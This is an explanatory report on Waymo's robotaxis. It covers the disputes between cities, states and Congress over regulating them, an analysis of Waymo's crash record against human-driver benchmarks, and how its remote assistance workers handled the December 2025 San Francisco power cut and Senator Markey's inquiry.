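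In 2025, Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance that would require the city to study driverless cars before any service could begin and require a human safety operator in each car. Waymo had been mapping the city's streets that year with human drivers.

Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would open in Washington, D.C., in 2026, although the District's law then required a person in the driver's seat, ready to take control. Mawakana still expected a 2026 launch when she spoke in February, but Washington wasn't among the four cities Waymo added between March and December.

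Waymo had been testing in Minneapolis with human drivers since the previous winter. On October 1, 2026, the city council passed an ordinance that would have required a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hail car. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and explained his reasons on television the next day, as Longworth (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. Frey considered the measure effectively a ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety" instead. Supporters argued that it would protect thousands of ride-hail jobs, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

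On October 15 the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Robin Wonsley, a council member who supported the ordinance, promised to try again. That week St. Paul's council told its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data and worker protections.

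Frey had a point about the ordinance's effect. A robotaxi with a paid monitor aboard costs at least as much in labor as an ordinary taxi, so few companies would run one except as a test. A majority of the council wanted the rule anyway. Such a rule could never have reached a vote in Austin or Miami.

### States or cities

During the CPUC's review of Waymo's latest expansion, the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the area's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether Waymo can operate there at all. It warned that stalled Waymo cars could block trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, when Waymo's service broke down. It also argued that Waymo would damage the taxi trade. Its taxi advisory committee added that taxis already face stricter local oversight than app-based services, and that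 driverless cars would widen the gap.

Waymo replied that the commission had already considered and rejected a local veto because it would make rules differ from place to place. The commission's staff agreed that the protests fell outside their review, which could decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They referred questions about safe driving to the DMV, and questions about taxis and local control to a separate CPUC proceeding on driverless-car policy. Waymo had admitted its first public riders in San Diego by December.

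The decision followed the commission's rules, but it also shows why cities feel excluded. The transit agency was worried about particular tracks and bus routes, and the review that opened San Diego to paid service had no way to consider that concern. The staff did ask Waymo about the safety of its riders and the public during large breakdowns, but the transit agency had no part in approving the answers.

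Waymo's case for statewide rules is strongest on the driving itself. Greater Los Angeles contains dozens of separate cities, and a single ride may cross several of them. A car can't sensibly follow different rules for yielding or changing lanes in each one. A state agency can also afford engineers to review a safety case, which most cities can't. Florida's legislature cited uniformity as the purpose of its ban on local rules. In California, 29 groups and individuals supported Waymo's request, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Federation of the Blind of California and the California Bicycle Coalition. They wrote in favor of the service, though, which doesn't mean they opposed a role for cities.

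The argument for uniform rules is weaker on matters that differ from street to street, such as where cars wait and how they behave around trolley lines and during parades. City governments run the fire engines and buses that stopped cars delay. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, argues that the failures seen elsewhere would be far worse in New York. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) urges cities to be cautious. San Francisco can't revoke Waymo's permits. In July 2026, after traffic jams on the Fourth of July, it took its complaints to the federal government, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

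As one compromise, California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials temporarily bar driverless cars from a small area, while the state keeps control of permits. A company must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes of being notified. Similar arrangements could cover planned street closures or data sharing without giving each city a veto.

### The push for a national law

In February 2026 Waymo asked the Senate for national standards, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, appeared before the Commerce Committee with an executive from Tesla. A federal law could replace state-by-state campaigns like the one that failed in New York later that month. But if the law only set standards for the driving system, states could still decide who may carry paying passengers.

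The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, which would have stopped states from regulating how driverless vehicles perform, but a companion bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, revived the name in 2026. His version would require companies to prepare a safety case and would again limit what states can regulate. It would also let each manufacturer build up to 90,000 vehicles a year under an exemption from federal standards, up from 2,500. The higher limit matters most to companies whose cars have no steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox.

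Supporters have looked to pass such a law as part of the large transportation bill that Congress renews every few years. The House version, introduced in May 2026 as the BUILD America 250 Act, would authorize $580 billion over five years, according to NACo (2026), which represents county governments. The bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when petitioners were urging Democrats to abandon it over other safety concerns, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

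The Trump administration may act first, through regulation. In July 2026 it was working on safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road in response to a series of mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a national strategy that promised to prioritize safety and "cut red tape", according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

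New federal standards could limit the states even if Congress passes no new law. Under existing law, once NHTSA has set a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state can't enforce a different standard for it. A federal rule on how driverless cars must respond to school buses or emergency vehicles might override parts of California's rules. Courts would probably have to decide whether a given state rule is a vehicle standard or a traffic law.

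## Does Waymo crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Waymo reports 82% fewer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, found 81% fewer using a different method and older data. There is much less evidence on deaths, freeway driving and newly opened cities.

### Miles driven and miles analyzed

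Waymo passed 200 million rider-only miles in February 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers covers fewer miles, because the company has to wait for federal crash data and leaves out cities where it has driven too little. Its analysis through December 2025, the end of the last full quarter before the milestone, covered 170.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

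In June, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) extended the analysis to more than 220 million miles and included Atlanta for the first time. The "over 270 million miles" Waymo cited in September is 271.3 million miles through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix. The comparison excludes the cities that opened in 2026 and all driving since June. In California alone, Waymo drove another 33.3 million miles from July through September, according to state data compiled by Hubbard.

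### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo publishes its results online in its Safety Impact Data Hub. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA under a 2021 rule, the Standing General Order. Many of the reported crashes involve only trivial contact. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

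Since June 2025, NHTSA has no longer required companies to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. In response, Waymo (2025) dropped its comparison of all property-damage crashes, because no record of human crashes uses the same cutoff. Companies must still report any crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag goes off.

Waymo sorts the reports into overlapping levels of severity. "Any injury" means someone reported being hurt, however slightly, whether in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on the street. "Airbag deployment" means an airbag went off in any of the vehicles. "Serious injury or worse" means the police report recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A crash counts no matter who caused it, as long as something touched the Waymo and the Waymo wasn't legally parked.

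Waymo then divides each count by its rider-only miles. For human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash, but both drivers have crashed and the mileage total includes both cars. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. The second figure is the right one to compare with Waymo's rate, because Waymo also counts each of its vehicles that crashes.

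The human benchmark starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for location by dividing each area into small map cells and weighting each cell's human crash rate by the miles Waymo drives there. Suppose Waymo drove 80% of its miles downtown, where people crash 5 times per million miles, and 20% in suburbs, where they crash 2 times per million miles. The benchmark would be 4.4 crashes per million miles, even if local people drove mostly in the suburbs.

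The last step adjusts for crashes that aren't reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. This gives a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 2.6 from police records alone. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favors human drivers slightly, since some of their crashes of these kinds also go unreported.

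### Results through June 2026

The table compares Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million miles with the number expected over the same distance at the human benchmark rate. The crash counts are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals were recalculated with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for small counts, and assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

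| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals show how much chance could have affected the results. They are narrow for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments because Waymo has had enough of them to measure its rate well. The interval for serious crashes is wider because there were only three, but even its lower end is a large reduction. The intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, which are a bigger source of doubt.

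Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle, against 72. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, against 93, and nine injured cyclists, against 65. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where a stopped car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had 88 of these, against a predicted 169, and they make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

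Waymo's safety record also remained good as the service grew. Between the December and June versions of the hub, Waymo added about 100 million miles and 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to December. The rate of airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of serious crashes stayed at three, but the count for recent months could still rise because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report.

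Researchers at Waymo developed this method in a series of peer-reviewed papers. In 2024 Kusano and colleagues reported an 80% lower injury rate over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into 11 types. Jang notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) that the largest reduction in the 2025 paper was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

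In September, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries because of its cars. That figure is the benchmark's 1,024 injury crashes minus Waymo's 183, so it is an estimate that depends heavily on the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference is a little over 500, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%.

### What other researchers found

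The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* is the most useful check on Waymo's work because it handles unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 through December 2024. After they combined duplicates and removed cases such as crashes on private property, 736 crashes remained. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, trying to ignore the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

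Waymo had driven about 50 million miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes that injured or killed someone was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Seven of Waymo's 64 crashes had an unknown level of injury. If all seven had hurt someone, that rate would still be about 72% lower.

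Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in only 555,000 miles. There were also too few crashes to confirm what Waymo reports about cyclists. Three of the 64 crashes involved a cyclist, a slightly higher rate than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to well over three times as high.

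Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes, or 8%, and possibly in another 5. It ran into the back of another vehicle only twice. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 serious crashes from several months up to mid-2025 and reached a similar conclusion. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off.

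Insurance claims are another way to compare crash rates, since injured people and car owners have good reason to file them. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a study that found nine property damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those of human drivers in the same areas. Some of that difference could come from Waymo's newer cars, so the researchers also compared Waymo with people driving vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's rates were still 86% and 90% lower.

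Jang's crash study covers the types of crashes driverless cars have, not how often they crash. It therefore needs no mileage figures and can include companies such as Cruise, which did not publish enough mileage for a comparison of rates. Jang used an AI model to classify the crash descriptions in federal reports, then compared the results with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle.

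California's figures are broader but harder to interpret. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the CPUC for the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, when it drove fewer miles. Hubbard calculates the third-quarter rate as 6.0 per million miles. That is about nine times Waymo's injury rate because the state counts any contact, however minor. Nobody keeps such a record for human drivers, so the figures are useful for tracking whether Waymo is improving but not for judging whether it crashes less often than they do.

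### Deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even Waymo's mileage is too small for a reliable estimate of its death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.25, near the middle of that range, 200 million miles of human driving would result in about 2.5 deaths.

If Waymo's cars were exactly that deadly, they would be expected to have 2.5 deaths in 200 million miles, and the chance of having none would be e^−2.5, or about 8%. Even a record of no deaths at the February milestone would therefore have been weak evidence that they were safer. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to 3.4 and the chance of none falls to about 3%.

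Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. According to the published accounts, other drivers or riders were at fault in both.

The first happened in San Francisco on a Sunday evening in January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, killing a dog and a passenger in one of the cars. One of the stopped cars was an empty Waymo. According to NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban, federal records contain no earlier fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

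The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 a.m. on September 14, 2025. An empty Waymo was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist, who died. The driver of that vehicle fled. This account is from a Waymo spokesperson, quoted by a local station and then in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Police were looking for the driver who fled.

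Both crashes are probably among the three in Waymo's serious-injury category. If so, in at least two of the three, someone else drove into a Waymo that was stopped or yielding.

The IIHS data offer a better comparison for these two crashes than the national death rate, which counts each death once, however many vehicles the crash involved, and includes freeways and rural roads. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 drivers had fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a driver covering 271.3 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes, regardless of fault.

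Waymo has had two fatal crashes, compared with the six expected of average human drivers over the same distance. At the average human rate, there would be two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. This suggests that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it isn't conclusive. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

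Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's driving system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's simulations of its own software, so they are weaker evidence than a record on the road.

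### How the comparison could mislead

Waymo has an interest in these results. It files the crash reports, supplies the mileage and designed the benchmark, and even the IIHS study relies on its mileage. Still, an error big enough to reverse the finding seems unlikely. An 82% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims. NHTSA can penalize a company that hides crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

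Judgments about fault deserve more suspicion because outside researchers rely on descriptions written by Waymo, and Jang found signs that company descriptions can influence a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the AI model given the companies' descriptions classified only seven that way. The researchers at IIHS may have read more carefully, but they used the same kind of text, so Waymo's true share of blame could be higher than 8%.

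The choice of human benchmark can greatly change the result. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS calculated 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the crowded streets where its cars usually drive.

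Waymo's approach seems fairer, since dense streets are more dangerous for any driver. But Waymo's advantage holds with either approach. Its injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 47% below the lower IIHS figure, even though Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that many people would never report.

Both benchmarks describe average driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benchmarks therefore compare Waymo with how people actually drive, not how well they could. This comparison is right for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary traffic, but less suitable for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober Uber driver. Waymo says no public data exist to calculate crash rates for ride-hail drivers in the same way, so the size of its advantage over them is unknown.

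Empty cars complicate the comparison, partly because they have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the 64 IIHS crashes were unoccupied. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Among the more serious crashes in that study, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers, and 66% of those involving human drivers.

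A rough test is to assume that Waymo's injury crashes would rise in that same proportion if every car carried someone. Waymo would then have had about 285 instead of 183, still 72% below the benchmark. Crashes that set off an airbag provide another check, because Waymo says its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Those crashes are also down 82%.

Empty miles also complicate the comparison because they add to the distance Waymo drives. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. A person who drives to dinner covers only the distance there, while a Waymo may first have to drive to the pickup. If the California share held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles driven with a rider. That is 66% below the benchmark for human drivers, a smaller advantage than the 82% for all miles but still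 a large one.

None of these results apply to freeways. Teoh and colleagues excluded them because driverless Waymos didn't use them during the study, though freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in those areas. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its good record on city streets is little guide to how it performs on freeways, because the hazards are different. For example, a car that stops unexpectedly on a freeway may have traffic approaching at 70 mph.

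Early figures from new cities also need caution. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly worse than that of human drivers, but Waymo had barely begun driving there. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in the city, and its injury rate was 84% below the benchmark. Atlanta's early figures are encouraging, with an injury rate 87% below the benchmark and no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles by June.

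Jang's insurance paper estimates how far an insurer should trust such records. It gives each city a credibility weight from 0 (use only the overall average) to 1 (use only the city's own record). The weights for Waymo's four oldest markets were only 0.12 to 0.46, so even their records couldn't yet be used alone, and cities such as Dallas and Miami have far less data. The comparison also includes no city with much snow, so it can't show how the cars would do in a Denver winter.

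### The child in Santa Monica

An injury rate also counts very different mistakes equally. In November 2025 a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car, according to a federal report that KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes. A human driver who heard the screams would probably have moved. Other failures, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a freeway work zone or blocking an ambulance, appear in the crash figures only if they lead to a collision.

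The hardest case to judge, which KQED put in its headline, happened on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo struck a 9-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during student drop-off. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police.

Waymo said the child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo also said that, according to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

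The claim is plausible. A computer can begin braking sooner than a person can, and a fraction of a second matters at such short range. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The modeled human driver also notices the child sooner than many real drivers would have.

But the comparison appears to assume that the human would have been driving at the same speed before braking, which matters because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the Waymo had braked just as hard over the same distance from slightly under 16 mph, it would have stopped before it reached the child. The same arithmetic, based on Waymo's figures, suggests that the attentive human, who starts braking later, could have stopped in time from about 12 mph. Some but not all drivers would have slowed to that speed on a street with parked cars and children arriving at school.

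NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28, partly to determine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Waymo's model can't be used to judge that, because it begins when the child appears, after the car's speed had been decided. The collision is presumably one of the seven in which a Waymo injured a pedestrian through June 2026, compared with 93 in the human benchmark, but a low total doesn't show that the car was driving at a safe speed on that street.

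The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, is also examining the collision. It lists all aspects as still under investigation and has not named a probable cause.

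## How much human help do the driverless cars need?

In ordinary conditions, Waymo's cars don't often need help from remote staff. In California in the third quarter of 2026, cars stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides. Remote help works much less well when many cars need it at once, as happened when a third of San Francisco lost power in December 2025.

### What happens when a car is unsure

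The driving system sends the request for help, and nobody monitors a particular car in case it needs assistance. Waymo explained the process in a letter of February 17, 2026, answering questions from Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, and sometimes when it could proceed without help but more information might be useful. Some requests are for routine checks, such as whether the cabin is clean or anyone is still inside.

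Each request goes to an available worker who has passed a test for that kind of task. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The car's question is often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement quoted by The Autopian. Workers can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it.

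When a remote worker suggests a path, the driving system checks it against what its sensors detect and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. This check works well for physical obstacles but is less useful when a worker answers a question wrongly, because the car sent the question when its software was unsure. In Austin, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

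Waymo says workers answer a car's questions in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before a worker replies. The car stays in control while it waits, and if it loses its connection, it is designed to find a place to pull over. But some questions may keep the car stopped until a worker answers, such as whether it can cross an intersection.

### Remote driving and roadside assistance

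In remote driving, a person at a distance steers and brakes the car. Waymo says it has never done this on public roads, though it has built one tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker in the United States can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of traffic. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

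Roadside assistance workers, by contrast, go to the car and can drive it away themselves.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, rejects the industry's distinction between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers of some kind, and that what matters is whether the car and its helper are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record partly answers this question. Remote help was available throughout the miles in that record, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes applies to the cars and their helpers together. It can't show how safe the cars would be without help, or when help comes late.

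### Staffing and frequency

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. Roughly half the workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in two cities in the Philippines. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time jobs, so keeping 70 workers on duty requires a total workforce of about 300.

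Waymo won't disclose how many requests for help its cars send. The best public substitute is a count of stops in California, which Hubbard reports from the company's CPUC filings. The second-quarter figures below are calculated from the changes he gives between the two quarters.

| California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | About 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
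| Rides | About 4.21 million | 4.08 million |
| Stops for remote assistance | About 138,000 | 161,824 |
| Stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Stops per 100 rides | About 3.3 | About 4.0 |

In the third quarter, a car stopped for help about once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was flat, but the rate per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove many more miles without passengers and needed help on those too.

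The true number of requests is higher, possibly much higher. Hubbard doesn't specify how long a stop must last to count. The figure probably follows CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which defines a "stoppage event" as a stop from which a car can't proceed without outside help. Under that rule, companies include stops of 30 seconds or more in their fleet totals and give details of each stop lasting at least two minutes. A question that a worker answers in ten seconds, or while the car is still moving, wouldn't be counted.

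A rough calculation suggests that such requests make up most of the work. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February. At the California rate, they would have stopped for help about 20,000 times a week. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so each would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. If a typical exchange takes seconds, either the workers spend most of their time on requests missing from that count, or Waymo keeps many of them in reserve for busy periods.

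Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, so staffing wouldn't have to grow as fast as mileage. The flat rate in California neither supports nor disproves this claim. It covers only two quarters, and requests could have fallen even if longer stops did not. Waymo also suspended freeway service from May to the end of July, which changed the mix of roads.

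If the rate stays flat, a service that drives twice as many miles will have twice as many stops, and at the same workload per worker it will need about 140 workers on duty instead of 70. It might need somewhat fewer, because random busy moments in different cities partly cancel out in a larger pool. Doubling rides rather than miles could take more than 140 workers if the share of empty miles keeps rising. Either way, hiring another 300 people is a small task compared with buying and running another 3,000 cars.

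A more serious problem is that requests for help aren't always random. One event can affect every car in a city, and the larger the fleet, the more cars it affects.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross.

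According to a timeline Waymo (2026) filed with the CPUC on January 30, the cars detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began sending some cars back to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. By about 5 p.m. the cars were sending requests for confirmation much faster than usual, and workers were taking longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and reopened most of the area the next day.

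Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo noted that some stops may have had other causes, including ordinary traffic. Waymo's entire California fleet averaged about 1,760 stops a day in the third quarter of 2026, probably including shorter ones.

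Several accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the area, and they averaged about two long stops each.

Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive by phone to take the cars off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo complied, but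 Lurie wanted the company to be "more proactive".

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller. The explanation is convincing, because workers can answer a few dozen requests quickly, but when requests arrive faster than they can answer them, the queue grows and every car waits longer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff who help each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

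Waymo has since changed the software so that staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there then have more information about why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. An alert now warns the company when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline workers further and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

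Reducing the number of requests for help is a better remedy than hiring enough people to answer them all, but most of the software changes only address dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also block streets, which would lead to different requests, and damage the phone network, which might leave the cars unable to send them. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can still find somewhere to pull over, though that would be harder on a street full of stopped traffic.

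At the March hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on workers in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location "had no implications" for what happened in December. He was probably right, since a slightly longer connection can't explain waits of several minutes. The number of workers mattered more, but Waymo's representatives couldn't say how many staff it had added for surges. They also declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, although the company had published both numbers two weeks earlier.

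Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance. The California DMV was already working on rules for remote staff, according to CBT News.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Waymo and six other companies. At a Senate hearing that week, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines. Markey objected to "having people overseas influencing American vehicles", according to Futurism. His office published his findings on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

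Markey's broadest complaint was secrecy. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles got human help, which he considered essential for judging how autonomous they were. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests wouldn't reveal much anyway, because the software resolves most of them itself. That is a fair point about the raw number, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led a worker to change the car's plan, which would have avoided that problem, and Waymo withheld that too. In early January, Waymo had also claimed confidentiality over its count of cars stalled during the power cut, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but it released its figures three weeks later without any evident harm.

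Markey also worried about delay. A signal between a car and a worker typically takes 150 milliseconds if the worker is in the United States and 250 milliseconds if the worker is abroad. He cited research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo replied that its workers don't drive and that the car handles any sudden hazard. Waymo has the better argument here. At 30 mph, a car travels about four feet in the extra tenth of a second, but the worker takes several seconds to look and answer. The car therefore has to check the advice against current conditions wherever the worker sits.

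The objection about licenses is harder to dismiss. Waymo's workers in the Philippines must hold a local driver's license but not an American one, and Markey found no other company with a similar policy. Waymo says it trains them on the traffic rules for the roads they handle, requires good English and a clean driving record, and retrains them every six months. Training could make up for the missing license if it covers the right situations. An American license doesn't guarantee correct answers either, but it shows that someone other than Waymo has tested the worker's knowledge of US traffic law.

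Markey argued that overseas offices may be subject to foreign laws and weaker data protection. Waymo said it encrypts the connection, bans personal devices from the workroom and limits each worker to the tools they have qualified to use. Only the US team can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which found that Waymo's practices followed the industry's own guidelines.

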